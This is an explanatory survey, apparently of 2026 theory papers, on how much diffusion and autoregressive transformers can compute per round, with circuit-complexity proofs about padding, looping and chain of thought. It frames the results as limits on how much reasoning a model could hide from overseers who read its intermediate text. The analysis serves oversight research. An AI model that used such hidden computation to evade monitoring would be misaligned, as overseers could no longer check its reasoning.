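# What diffusion language models can compute, compared with autoregressive chain of thought

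## How the two kinds of model generate text, and how their power is measured

A language model is a neural network that produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Autoregressive models, the kind behind most chatbots, write one token per round, from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks or random tokens and fill in or change many of them per round. The main theoretical question is which problems each kind can solve in a given number of rounds. The answer matters for hidden reasoning because people can read the text passed between rounds, but the numbers a network computes within a round are much harder to interpret. A model that can solve a hard problem in very few rounds can do most of the computation without leaving any text for an overseer to check.

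### One token at a time

Take the sentence "The dogs sleep in the barn", and suppose that each of its six words is one token. An autoregressive model that already has "The dogs sleep in the" finds the last word with one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. Nearly all language models of both kinds are transformers, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out what such a pass does. The network turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the word and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of *L* layers. In each layer an attention step brings to every position *i* a weighted average of information from other positions:

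$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The network computes the vectors *q*, *k* and *v* from the current contents of each position, using matrices it learned in training. The length of *q* and *k* is *d*. A second step then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "barn" should be among the most probable.

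Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer input adds parallel work but no consecutive steps. The number of layers, *L*, limits the consecutive steps and is fixed by the model's design. A single pass therefore cannot complete a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide.

Autoregressive decoding gets around this limit by running the network repeatedly. If *F(w)* is the token the model produces after the text *w*, decoding appends *F(w)* to *w*, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats. The example sentence takes six passes. A chain of thought is text generated in the same way before the answer. Asked where the dogs sleep, a model might first write "They are not in the house, and the only other building is the barn", and then the answer. Theorists measure a chain of thought by its number of intermediate tokens, as a function of the input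 length *n*. Each intermediate token adds another pass through all *L* layers. Later passes can also use the vectors that the network computed at earlier positions, but only from a lower layer to a higher one. Any chain of more than *L* successive layer computations therefore has to go through at least one written token.

### Many tokens at a time

A masked diffusion model starts with six blanks for the same sentence. Developers train such a model by hiding a random share of the tokens in a real text, from almost none to all of them, and having the network predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). To generate text, the model runs a series of denoising steps. In each step, one forward pass over all six positions produces a probability distribution for every blank, and an update then fills some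 of the blanks. The first step might fill in the two articles, giving "The _ _ _ the _". A second might add "sleep" and "in", and a third "dogs" and "barn". The model would then have used three passes, while the autoregressive model needed six. Attention also runs in both directions, so a word near the end of the sentence can influence one near the start.

Filling several blanks in one step can introduce errors because the model draws each token independently of the others. For example, "The dog sleeps" and "The dogs sleep" may both be likely, but if the model fills the second and third blanks together, it may produce "The dog sleep". Plain masked diffusion cannot fix this because it never changes a token after filling it in. Many newer systems add remasking, which turns some tokens back into blanks for a later step to refill, or train the network to overwrite its own tokens directly.

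The order in which such a model fills positions affects what it can compute. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) presents a theoretical model that splits each step between a planner, which picks the positions to fill, and a predictor, which picks the tokens to put there. A good planner can leave the hard positions until easier ones have supplied the missing information. The planner may also reopen filled positions, but the paper shows that a model without this ability can imitate one that has it if it gets extra output space.

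Uniform diffusion starts from random tokens instead of blanks, for example "cup seven of green walked under". At every step until the process stops, the model may replace any token with any other, including tokens it chose earlier. After one step the text might read "The seven sleep green the barn", and after another "The dogs sleep in the barn". According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models tend to train faster and fit text better, while uniform models perform better with very few steps.

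Both methods as described need the length of the text in advance. Block diffusion avoids this by generating the text in blocks from left to right and running diffusion within each block. With blocks of three tokens, the model would first denoise three positions into "The dogs sleep", then freeze them and denoise the next three into "in the barn". Blocks of one token would give ordinary autoregressive decoding. A block diffusion model can also write out a chain of thought block by block, so it can use extra computation both to generate more text and to run more denoising steps on the same text.

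Kuleshov and colleagues list the settings of three model families with open weights. LLaDA uses masks and blocks of 32 tokens, and at each step commits the tokens the network considers most probable. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion works the same way with blocks of 16, and can fall back to plain autoregressive decoding. Google's DiffusionGemma is a uniform diffusion model with blocks of 256 tokens. Its sampler decides which tokens to accept using the entropy of the predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. DiffusionGemma also passes some of the network's internal vectors, along with the tokens, from one denoising step to the next. This improves the text, but a person who reads the draft between steps does not see those vectors. All three families are smaller than the frontier autoregressive models, and their developers trained them with less computing power and data.

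### Circuits as a common yardstick

Rounds alone are a poor unit of comparison, because a round of one model can involve more computation than a round of the other. Theorists therefore translate both models into Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates that turn a string of input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work simultaneously, so depth corresponds to running time on unlimited parallel hardware, and size to the amount of hardware. A transformer behaves much like a circuit of fixed depth, because it has a fixed number of layers, each working on all positions at once.

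A circuit handles inputs of a single length. A problem such as parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a string is odd, therefore needs a family of circuits, one for every length *n*. Complexity classes sort problems by how these circuits must grow with *n*. Theorists usually require that a simple procedure can produce the circuit for each length, so that the answers can't just be built into the circuits. In every class below, circuit size may grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

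| Class | Depth | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority gates | parity |
| NC1 | proportional to log *n* | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | working out whether a formula of ANDs and ORs is true |
| NC | a fixed power of log *n* | as for NC1 | whether a route joins two points in a network |
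| P | any polynomial | as for NC1 | finding the output of a given circuit on a given input |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding majority gates lets a constant-depth circuit count, so it can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd. Padding a majority gate with constant inputs makes it test whether at least *k* of the *n* bits are ones. A first layer runs this test for every *k* at once. A few more gates then check whether, for some odd *k*, the string has at least *k* ones but not *k* + 1. The depth does not depend on *n*. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits cannot compute parity without majority gates.

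Two-input gates can also compute parity, but at greater depth. They combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and reach the answer after about log₂ *n* rounds, which is ten for 1,024 bits. The route problem in the table needs more depth. Given the pairs of points connected by at most *k* links, a circuit can find the pairs connected by at most 2*k* by checking every possible midpoint in parallel, so log₂ *n* doublings are enough. Each doubling involves an OR over up to *n* midpoints, which takes log *n* levels of two-input gates, so the total depth is on the order of (log *n*)². Computer scientists regard NC as the class of problems that parallel hardware can speed up dramatically.

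P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Its example in the table, the circuit value problem, looks sequential because you have to know a gate's inputs before you can compute its output. It is also "P-complete", meaning that a simple translation turns any problem in P into an instance of it. If it had a shallow circuit, everything in P would be in NC. Svete and Sabharwal name linear programming and grammar membership as other P-complete problems.

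### The permutation word problem

The most common test problem in this field is the permutation word problem. Given five cups in a row and a list of *n* rearrangements to apply in order (such as "swap the first two" or "move every cup one place to the right and the last to the front"), the task is to find the final order of the cups. In the yes-or-no version, the task is to decide whether every cup is back where it started. The problem isolates the task of tracking a changing state, which a reader also does when following the position in a chess game or the values of variables in a program.

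The simplest method is to follow the cups through the list one rearrangement at a time, which takes *n* consecutive easy steps. A chain of thought can do this by writing down the order after every step. A faster method merges rearrangements in parallel. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one, and there are only 120 possible rearrangements of five cups, so a small fixed circuit can merge any neighbouring pair. Merging all the pairs at once halves the list, and about log₂ *n* halvings reduce it to one rearrangement, so the problem is in NC1.

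The word problem for permutations of five or more objects is also as hard as anything in NC1, which makes it NC1-complete. David Barrington proved this in 1986, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the theorem. Barrington's construction turns a circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of permutations. Leaving the cups alone represents "false", and a particular rearrangement that cycles all five represents "true". If the lists for the two inputs of an AND gate have combined effects *a* and *b*, the gate's list consists of the first list, the second list, a list that undoes *a*, and a list that undoes *b*, in that order. If either input's list leaves the cups alone, everything cancels and the cups do not move. If both effects are cycles, then for a suitable choice of cycles the combination is again a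 cycle of all five cups, so the new list encodes "true" exactly when both inputs do. (NOT takes only a small adjustment, and AND and NOT together give OR.) Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long, so the final length is at most four to the power of a multiple of log *n*, which is polynomial in *n*.

The trick fails with four or fewer cups, because repeatedly combining shuffles in this do-and-undo way eventually leaves every cup where it started, whatever the inputs. The corresponding word problems lie in TC0. This is why the number five appears in so many papers about language models.

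### Precision

The number of bits each number inside the network can hold affects the results considerably. If attention takes a plain average over *n* positions, every weight is 1/*n*, which a format with a fixed number of bits rounds to zero once *n* is large enough. A fixed number of bits also can't record every position in a long enough input, since telling 1,024 positions apart takes ten bits and telling a million apart takes twenty. Unlimited precision is unrealistic because a single number could then store an unlimited amount of information, which no hardware allows.

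Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual compromise, in which precision, the number of bits used to store each number, grows in proportion to log *n*. Svete and Sabharwal keep precision fixed and let the model's width, the length of its vectors, grow with log *n* instead. They argue that this is closer to current practice, where developers store numbers at low precision but use very long vectors. Either choice lets the network identify each position, but they differ in what a single pass can compute. With growing precision, a network can count by accurately adding up *n* small contributions, and a single pass falls within TC0, whereas with fixed precision it falls within AC0.

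Actual models don't grow in this way, but assuming that they do is fairly harmless. Numbering the positions in a context of 256,000 tokens takes 18 bits, and a vector of several thousand 16-bit numbers can hold far more than that. A more serious limitation is that all these results concern expressivity, meaning whether some setting of the network's weights solves a problem at every input length. They don't establish whether training would find that setting. Svete and Sabharwal suspect that transformers would have difficulty learning the planning that their own constructions require.

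### Which separations are proved

Each class in the table contains the ones above it:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{NC} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict, because the larger class contains parity and the smaller one does not. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved either. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 = P remains open, so constant-depth circuits might be able to do everything that polynomial time can.

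These two conjectures, TC0 versus NC1 and NC versus P, were not among the famous problems in complexity theory that AI systems settled in the autumn of 2026. The best-known of those was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic puzzle 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), as the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic*. The hypothesis concerned how slow the best algorithm for a very hard problem must be, while the two conjectures concern whether shallow circuits can solve problems that already have fast algorithms.

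Two results from November are more relevant because they prove limits on circuits. The first is VP ≠ VNP, for which Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains it as a limit on circuits that add and multiply numbers. It does not carry over to the logic gates used here. The second is a bound for element distinctness, which means deciding whether all items in a list differ. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) connects OpenAI's proof to ordinary Boolean circuits, whose size must grow faster than linearly to solve the problem. But a circuit can solve it with constant depth and about *n*² comparisons by comparing all pairs at once. The problem is therefore in AC0, so no bound on the size of circuits for it could separate the larger classes.

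Some theorems about language models therefore depend on unproven conjectures, while others do not. Results that a model *can* solve something usually come with an explicit construction and need no conjecture. The proof that a single fixed-precision pass cannot compute parity is also unconditional, because it relies on the proven separation between AC0 and TC0. With logarithmic precision, the claim that a single pass cannot solve the permutation word problem holds only if TC0 ≠ NC1. Svete and Sabharwal's claim that P-complete problems gain little from parallel denoising requires NC ≠ P. They also assume TC0 ≠ NC1 to prove that masked diffusion can solve more than chain of thought when both get only about log *n* rounds. That assumption looks avoidable for fixed-precision models. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a theorem that such models stay within AC0 even with a chain of thought of length log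 *n*. Parity is outside AC0, but masked diffusion can compute it in log *n* steps.

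## Proofs about transformers that write no intermediate text

A transformer that answers after one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0 if it stores its numbers in about log *n* bits. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in 2023. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the method used to prove this and most similar results, which is to design a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and connect the circuits in the order the network runs them. The same method shows how using fewer bits, adding blank tokens or repeating layers changes what a model can compute.

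### From layers to majority gates

Suppose every number in the network has *c* log₂ *n* bits, for some constant *c*. Each number then has only *n*ᶜ possible values, so a table of polynomial size can list the results of any operation on one or two numbers. A circuit can implement the table with one AND gate per row, which outputs 1 when the input matches that row, and one OR gate per output bit, which combines the AND gates for the rows where that bit is 1. Multiplication, division, rounding and the exponential function therefore take constant depth, without majority gates.

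The remaining step is to add many numbers at once. Attention sums over all *n* positions, first for the denominator of the softmax and then for the weighted average, and adding the terms one after another would take more depth as *n* grows. Majority gates avoid this growth in depth. A table turns each number into a row of *n*ᶜ wires with as many ones as the number's value, so 3 becomes 111 followed by zeros. The sum is then the total number of ones on all the wires, which one layer of gates can count in the same way as for parity. Negative terms are counted separately, and a final table subtracts their count.

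A whole layer now consists of five stages:

1. For all *n*² pairs of positions at once, multiply the entries of the query and the key and add up the products.
2. Look up the exponential of each score.
3. Add the exponentials for each position and divide by the total.
4. Multiply the value vectors by the resulting weights and add them.
5. Apply the second step of the layer, which consists of sums, products and comparisons with zero, to each position separately.

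Each stage has constant depth, so a layer takes some fixed number *D* of gate levels, and *L* layers take *LD*. A longer input adds gates to each level but no levels, as the definition of TC0 requires. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the TC0 bound still holds when the length of the vectors and the number of bits per entry both grow polynomially in *n*. The tables would then be too large, but majority gates can multiply and divide long numbers without them.

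### With a fixed number of bits

If the number of bits stays constant, the tables have constant size and only the sums change. A running total with a fixed number of bits has a maximum value and stays there after reaching it. The softmax denominator has only positive terms, so the circuit only has to compute the total up to that maximum. This requires testing, for example, whether at least seven of *n* bits are ones, where the threshold of seven does not grow with *n*. The circuit can do this by taking the AND of each group of seven positions and then the OR of the results, which uses about *n*⁷ AND gates and no majority gate.

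The weighted average also has negative terms, so its total can move up and down between a floor and a ceiling, but it can't cycle the way parity alternates between even and odd. If one total starts higher than another and both go through the same additions, it never ends up lower, so repeating the same additions eventually stops changing the total. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) cites theorems from 1965 and 1971 showing that first-order logic can describe any process with finitely many states and no such cycles. A first-order formula consists of statements like "there is a position where" and "at every position". A circuit evaluates the first kind with an OR over all positions and the second with an AND, so the whole pass stays within AC0.

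Longer vectors do not make up for low precision. Svete and colleagues define a position's volume, the amount of information it can hold, as the number of bits per entry times the number of entries. A volume of about log *n* is enough to tell the positions apart. But a model that gets this volume from a few high-precision entries can solve strictly more problems than one that gets it from many low-precision entries, because only high-precision entries can hold a count that grows with *n*. Even a polynomial number of low-precision entries leaves the model in AC0. Only the numbers that the network computes as it runs need the extra precision. Its weights can have lower precision, and developers often do store them that way.

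### Which positions attention can combine

Theorists often replace the softmax with one of two simpler rules. In unique hard attention, each position copies from the single position with the highest score. In averaging hard attention, it averages equally over all positions tied for the highest score.

Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank proved in 2022 that unique hard attention keeps a model in AC0 at any precision. With one attention head per layer, each layer combines a position's contents with those of one other position. After *L* layers, a position holds a combination of at most 2ᴸ input tokens, and about log *n* bits are enough to record which ones. A circuit can find the highest score by comparing all pairs of scores, which requires no counting. Pablo Barceló and colleagues later showed that these models cannot solve some problems in AC0. Averaging hard attention can count, and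 with logarithmic precision it keeps a model in TC0, as softmax attention does.

A softmax can only approximate hard attention, and the approximation gets worse as the input grows. If the best position scores 10 higher than every other, each of the others gets about 1/22,000 of the best position's weight. With more than about 22,000 other positions, they get more weight in total than the best one. Svete and colleagues let the softmax become sharper as the input grows, and prove that with logarithmic precision it can reproduce averaging hard attention exactly.

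Autoregressive models let each position attend only to earlier positions, while masked diffusion models let it attend to all of them. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that two-way attention is strictly more powerful when the model produces no intermediate text. They also report that the limits of two-way models are harder to prove, because new lower bounds for these models would imply lower bounds for a class of circuits on which the standard techniques fail.

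### Parity, brackets and permutations

The table shows how these bounds apply to four problems. "Yes" means that some model of the given kind succeeds at every length, if it has enough width or blank tokens.

| Problem | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| brackets nested at most *D* deep | yes | yes |
| parity | no | yes |
| brackets nested to any depth | no | yes |
| permutation word problem | no | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

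The theorem that parity lies outside AC0 implies that these transformers cannot compute it. In *Parity is not in AC0*, Meiburg (2026) announced a proof of that theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

With logarithmic precision, a model can solve parity in two steps. One attention head averages the bits to get *c*/*n*, where *c* is the number of ones. A later head then looks up position *c* in the text, whose vector can record whether *c* is odd. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) does such lookups with a code that represents a number *z* by the vector (*z*, 1, −*z*, −1), rescaled to a standard length. After rescaling, (*c*/*n*, 1/*n*, −*c*/*n*, −1/*n*) and (*c*, 1, −*c*, −1) are the same vector, so the network never has to multiply by *n*. The dot product of two codes is largest when their numbers are equal, so attention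 finds the right position.

Brackets are balanced if a running total that adds 1 for every opening bracket and subtracts 1 for every closing one never falls below zero and ends at zero. A threshold circuit can compute all *n* running totals in parallel. If there are several kinds of bracket, the circuit also has to find each closing bracket's partner, which is the nearest earlier opening bracket at the same level. It can do this by comparing all pairs of positions, so the problem is in TC0.

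An AC0 circuit can't recognise balanced brackets, because it could then solve parity too. Given *n* bits, we replace each 1 with an opening bracket and each 0 with a closing one, then add *n* opening brackets in front and 2*k* closing brackets behind. The running total of opening minus closing brackets can't fall below zero before the final group, so the whole text balances exactly when *k* of the bits are ones. Running this test for every odd *k* and taking the OR would give parity. If nesting never goes deeper than a fixed *D* levels, though, the running total has only *D* + 1 allowed values, so no counting is necessary and first-order logic can describe the balanced texts. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2024 theorem that one-way models with unique hard attention and no position codes recognise exactly the languages that this logic can describe.

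Checking whether the brackets in a logical formula match is easier than finding the formula's value. Finding the value is as hard as the permutation word problem, so a transformer with logarithmic precision could do it in a single pass only if TC0 = NC1.

For constant precision, the proof needs no conjecture because parity is a special case of the permutation problem. If every 1 means "swap the first two cups" and every 0 means "leave the cups alone", the cups finish in their original order exactly when the number of ones is even.

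The permutation problem is hard for a single pass because it needs more consecutive steps than the pass has, not because it needs too much work. The problem is a regular language, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise it in one reading. Here the states are the 120 orders of the cups. Göller and Manuel note that every regular language has circuits of linear size and logarithmic depth, and a single pass can do far more than a linear amount of work.

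Proving that TC0 ≠ NC1 may take only a slightly stronger bound on circuit size than those known for parity. *TC0 wires*, an August 2026 entry in a list of open problems, gives the known bound for parity: a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs about *n* to the power 1 + *c*⁻ᵈ wires, with *c* ≈ 2.41. At depth three that is roughly *n*^1.07. A bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every *c* greater than 1, would prove TC0 ≠ NC1, but nobody has found one.

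### Blank tokens add width

A single pass compares about *n*² pairs of positions in each attention layer, while a circuit in TC0 may have *n*³ or *n*¹⁰ gates. Padding tokens, which carry no information, close this gap because each one gives the network another position at which to compute in parallel.

For example, a transformer can use blank tokens to check whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The input is followed by *n*³ blank tokens, one for each way to pick three places in the list. At each blank token, the transformer computes the three places from the token's position, retrieves the numbers there and checks their sum. A last attention head then checks whether any of the sums is zero.

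Merrill and Sabharwal extend this idea to every problem in TC0. They start from an older theorem that first-order logic describes all of TC0 if it includes the quantifier "for most pairs of positions". A formula with *k* variables gets *n*ᵏ blanks, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula. To decide whether a statement holds for some position *i*, a blank attends to all blanks that assign the same positions to the other variables. If the statement is true at *c* of those *n* blanks, the average is *c*/*n*. The statement holds for some position if the average exceeds 1/(2*n*), and for every position if it exceeds (2*n* − 1)/(2*n*). "Most pairs" works the same way, with *n*² blanks and a threshold of one half.

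For the reverse direction, adding a polynomial number of blanks makes the input only polynomially longer and leaves the number of layers unchanged, so the earlier circuit construction still gives TC0. A polynomially padded model with logarithmic precision can therefore solve exactly the problems in TC0. Such models were already known to stay within the class, but in 2024 Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman had left open whether they could solve every problem in it.

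Merrill and Sabharwal proved their result for averaging hard attention, with one set of weights for every input length. Svete and colleagues also cover softmax attention, for models that a simple program can build separately for each length. They show that neither the type of attention nor the width of the vectors changes the class of problems the models can solve. For constant precision, the corresponding class is AC0. This finding builds on a 2025 result by Charles London and Varun Kanade.

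Padding also removes the difference between one-way and two-way attention. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a one-way model with *L* layers can simulate a two-way model if it gets *Ln* blanks. The blanks form *L* blocks of *n* positions, and each block computes one layer of the two-way model. Every position in a block can attend to the whole previous block, because that block comes earlier in the text. Two-way attention alone therefore does not let a diffusion model solve problems in a single pass that an autoregressive model with enough blanks cannot.

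No one has proved whether a model without padding can solve every problem in TC0. Svete and colleagues conjecture that it can't if each position holds about log *n* bits. The circuit for an unpadded pass has at most some fixed polynomial size, such as *n*⁴, and larger circuits of the same depth might solve more problems. Theorists have proved that larger circuits do solve more for AC0, when each input length may have its own unrelated circuit, but they haven't proved it for TC0.

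For overseers, the result sets a limit on what blank tokens can hide. A model could use them for a very large amount of parallel computation that leaves no readable trace. It could not use them to track five cups through an arbitrarily long list unless TC0 = NC1, however many blanks it had. (Whether trained models make use of filler text at all is a matter for experiments.)

### Repeated layers add depth

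A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces any output. With *r* loops over *L* layers, it can run up to *rL* layer computations in sequence without writing a token, and it needs no more weights than a model that runs the *L* layers once.

In these theorems, the number of loops can grow as a power of log *n*. AC*ᵈ* and TC*ᵈ* are defined like AC0 and TC0, except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to (log *n*)ᵈ instead of staying constant. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded models with logarithmic precision and (log *n*)ᵈ loops solve exactly the problems in TC*ᵈ*. Svete and colleagues proved that with constant precision, such models solve exactly the problems in AC*ᵈ*. As *d* increases, both sequences of classes approach NC.

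In one half of the proof, each pass through the looped block has constant depth, so *r* passes have depth proportional to *r*. The other half shows that loops can run any circuit of the permitted depth. It starts with finding a route between two points in a network, which log *n* loops can do by repeatedly extending the routes found so far. This is enough to compute any translation between problems that needs only about log *n* bits of working memory, and such a translation can turn every problem in the class into evaluating a given circuit. In each loop, the model then computes the outputs of the gates whose inputs are already available, so a circuit with (log *n*)ᵈ levels takes about that many loops.

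Merging neighbouring rearrangements solves the permutation word problem in log₂ *n* rounds, as in the parallel method for circuits, so a list of a million takes 20 rounds. Constant precision is enough because each merge involves only two of the 120 possible rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that log *n* loops can solve: graph connectivity, repeated matrix multiplication, evaluating logical formulas, and recognising context-free languages, a class that covers most programming-language grammars.

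Padding thus widens the circuit by adding gates to each level, while looping deepens it by adding levels. Most theorists believe that neither can replace the other. Extra precision helps only up to about log *n* bits, and Svete and colleagues suggest using loops for any further sequential computation. Separate layers would work just as well as repeated ones but would need many more weights. A polylogarithmic number of loops still cannot solve P-complete problems unless NC = P, whereas models that write a long chain of thought can solve them.

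### From growing inputs to actual models

None of these theorems gives the length at which a particular model fails. If merging neighbouring rearrangements takes two layers, a 40-layer network has room for 20 rounds of merging, so with the right weights it could track the cups through a list of about a million rearrangements in a single pass. The impossibility theorem would still hold, because it implies only that the same network must fail on some longer list.

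Trained networks fail much earlier. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on permutation problems and similar tasks with 8 to 128 steps. Models that answered without a chain of thought were accurate on short lists, but their accuracy fell towards chance on long ones. As expected, the drop came at longer lengths in models with more layers.

A second limitation is that solving a problem, in these theorems, means answering every input correctly, so a model that can't solve a problem could still be right almost always. For instance, nearly every random network with many links has a route between any two points, so always answering "yes" would score close to 100% on such networks. He et al. therefore define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on a given distribution of inputs. Some problems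 outside TC0 have a ceiling close to 100%, so the theorems matter little for them in practice.

The permutation problem is at the other extreme. He and colleagues use the 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, and cite a 2013 result that shallow circuits can do no better on random lists than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. (This too depends on an unproved assumption, since shallow circuits could solve the problem on every list if TC0 = NC1.) Random lists are hard because any list can be disguised as a random one. The disguise uses random rearrangements *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, with *r*₁ inserted after the first item, its inverse inserted before the second, and so on down the list. When each item is combined with its insertions, the new list is uniformly random, and its product is the original product followed by the last random rearrangement, which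 is easy to undo. A circuit that was right on 99% of random lists could therefore be used to solve any list, by disguising it several times, recovering an answer from each disguise and taking the most common one.

The upper bounds apply to every setting of the weights, so no training method can make a fixed network exceed them. The constructions for padding and looping show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Some of these constructions are also very artificial. In Svete and colleagues' constructions, for example, the position codes contain the wiring of the circuit, which each token uses to locate its inputs. For looped models with constant precision, the codes also contain the results of divisions that the network could not compute itself.

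The amount of padding is another obstacle, since one blank for each triple of positions in a 1,000-token input comes to a billion blanks, far more than a real system could process. Svete and colleagues note that the existing constructions do not establish how little padding a given problem needs, so a practical model might need far fewer blanks or might be unable to use the method at all.

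## Proofs about chain of thought

A transformer can overcome the limits of a single pass by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. With enough written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in P. The number of steps a particular problem requires is less certain, because the known lower bounds depend on how theorists model attention.

### How a written token adds depth

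Within one pass, information only moves up through the layers, so no layers remain to use a result computed in the last one. If the model writes the result as a token, the next pass turns it back into a vector at the bottom of the network, where all *L* layers can work on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. After *T* written tokens, a computation can have gone through about *L*(*T* + 1) layers in sequence, or about 40,000 for a 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens.

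This route carries little information, though. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector it is computed from holds thousands of numbers. A computation that needs more than *L* layers in a row must at some point fit its intermediate results into tokens. A row of dots works only as padding, so it adds no depth. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote dots instead of reasoning did no better than one that answered directly.

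### What each number of steps can solve

The gain depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the input length *n*. Most results in the table come from Li and colleagues and from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The last row is a 2026 theorem by Jiang and colleagues that Kolaitis and Sengupta include in their survey.

| Written tokens | Problems the model can solve | Precision | Attention | Source |
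|---|---|---|---|---|
| about log *n* | only problems in AC0 | constant | softmax | Li and colleagues |
| about log *n* | only problems in TC0 | logarithmic | softmax | Li and colleagues |
| about *n* | all regular languages, and some others | constant | softmax | Li and colleagues |
| about *n* | all regular languages, and some others | logarithmic | averaging hard | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly P | logarithmic | averaging hard | Merrill and Sabharwal |
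| polynomial in *n* | everything with polynomial-size circuits | constant | softmax | Li and colleagues |
| unlimited | everything a computer can solve | logarithmic | softmax | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

Short chains add little because a shallow circuit can try all of them at once. If the model writes *c* log₂ *n* binary tokens on an input of *n* symbols, there are only *n*ᶜ possible chains. The circuit checks every token of every chain in parallel. To check a token, it runs the network on the input and the chain's earlier tokens, then compares the output with that token. Each check takes a single pass, so the depth stays constant. Exactly one chain passes all its checks, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. For an input of 1,024 symbols, ten binary tokens give 1,024 possible chains, but 1,024 binary tokens give 2¹⁰²⁴, so the argument does not extend to chains of linear length.

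Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a weaker limit for chains of logarithmic length, and knew of no reasoning problem that such chains would help with. The TC0 limit in the table applies to numbers without an exponent. Li and colleagues left open whether it also holds for floating-point numbers rounded after every addition.

About *n* tokens are enough to simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, and therefore to solve the NC1-complete permutation word problem. Other problems in NC1 may need longer chains, because Barrington's translation can make the input polynomially longer.

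Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a limit from above. An ordinary computer can simulate *t* written steps by running *n* + *t* passes, each of which looks at no more than *n* + *t* positions. If CoT(*t*) stands for the problems that a transformer can solve with *t* written tokens, and TIME(*t*) for those that a Turing machine can solve in time proportional to *t*, then

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(n^2 + t^2)$$

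where the tilde means that powers of log *n* do not count. A linear chain can thus solve only problems that take roughly quadratic time. If *t* can be any polynomial, both ends of the formula become P, so the middle must be P as well. Li and colleagues arrive at a larger class because they allow separate weights for every input length, and those weights can contain information that would be hard or even impossible to compute.

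Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove similar results for familiar tasks in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, using softmax attention and logarithmic precision. With a chain of thought, a transformer with five layers can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length, and one with four layers can solve systems of linear equations. No fixed number of layers is enough without the chain unless TC0 = NC1. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, which keeps the set of possible numbers finite. For example, a chain modulo 11 might read 1 + 5 × (1 − 2) = 1 + 5 × 10 = 1 + 6 = 7. Each step performs one operation and copies the rest of the expression, so the chain can grow with the square of the expression's length.

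### Following an automaton, one token per step

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages simulates a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that recognises the language. For example, suppose a ball lies under the first of three cups. The symbol *a* means "swap the first two cups" and *b* means "swap the last two". The automaton's three states, 1, 2 and 3, give the position of the ball.

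The transformer reads a start marker and then the input, say *abab*. It writes the starting state, 1, and after that one new state per pass. To write the *k*-th new state, it has to combine the previous state with the *k*-th input symbol. The previous state is the token it wrote last, so the current pass already has it as input. The symbol is somewhere back in the text, and attention has to find it:

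1. At the latest written token, an attention head averages over the start marker and the *k* − 1 states written before that token. The start marker has the value 1 and the states have the value 0, so the average is 1/*k*.
2. At the *j*-th input symbol, a head has already averaged over the *j* positions before it in the same way and obtained 1/*j*.
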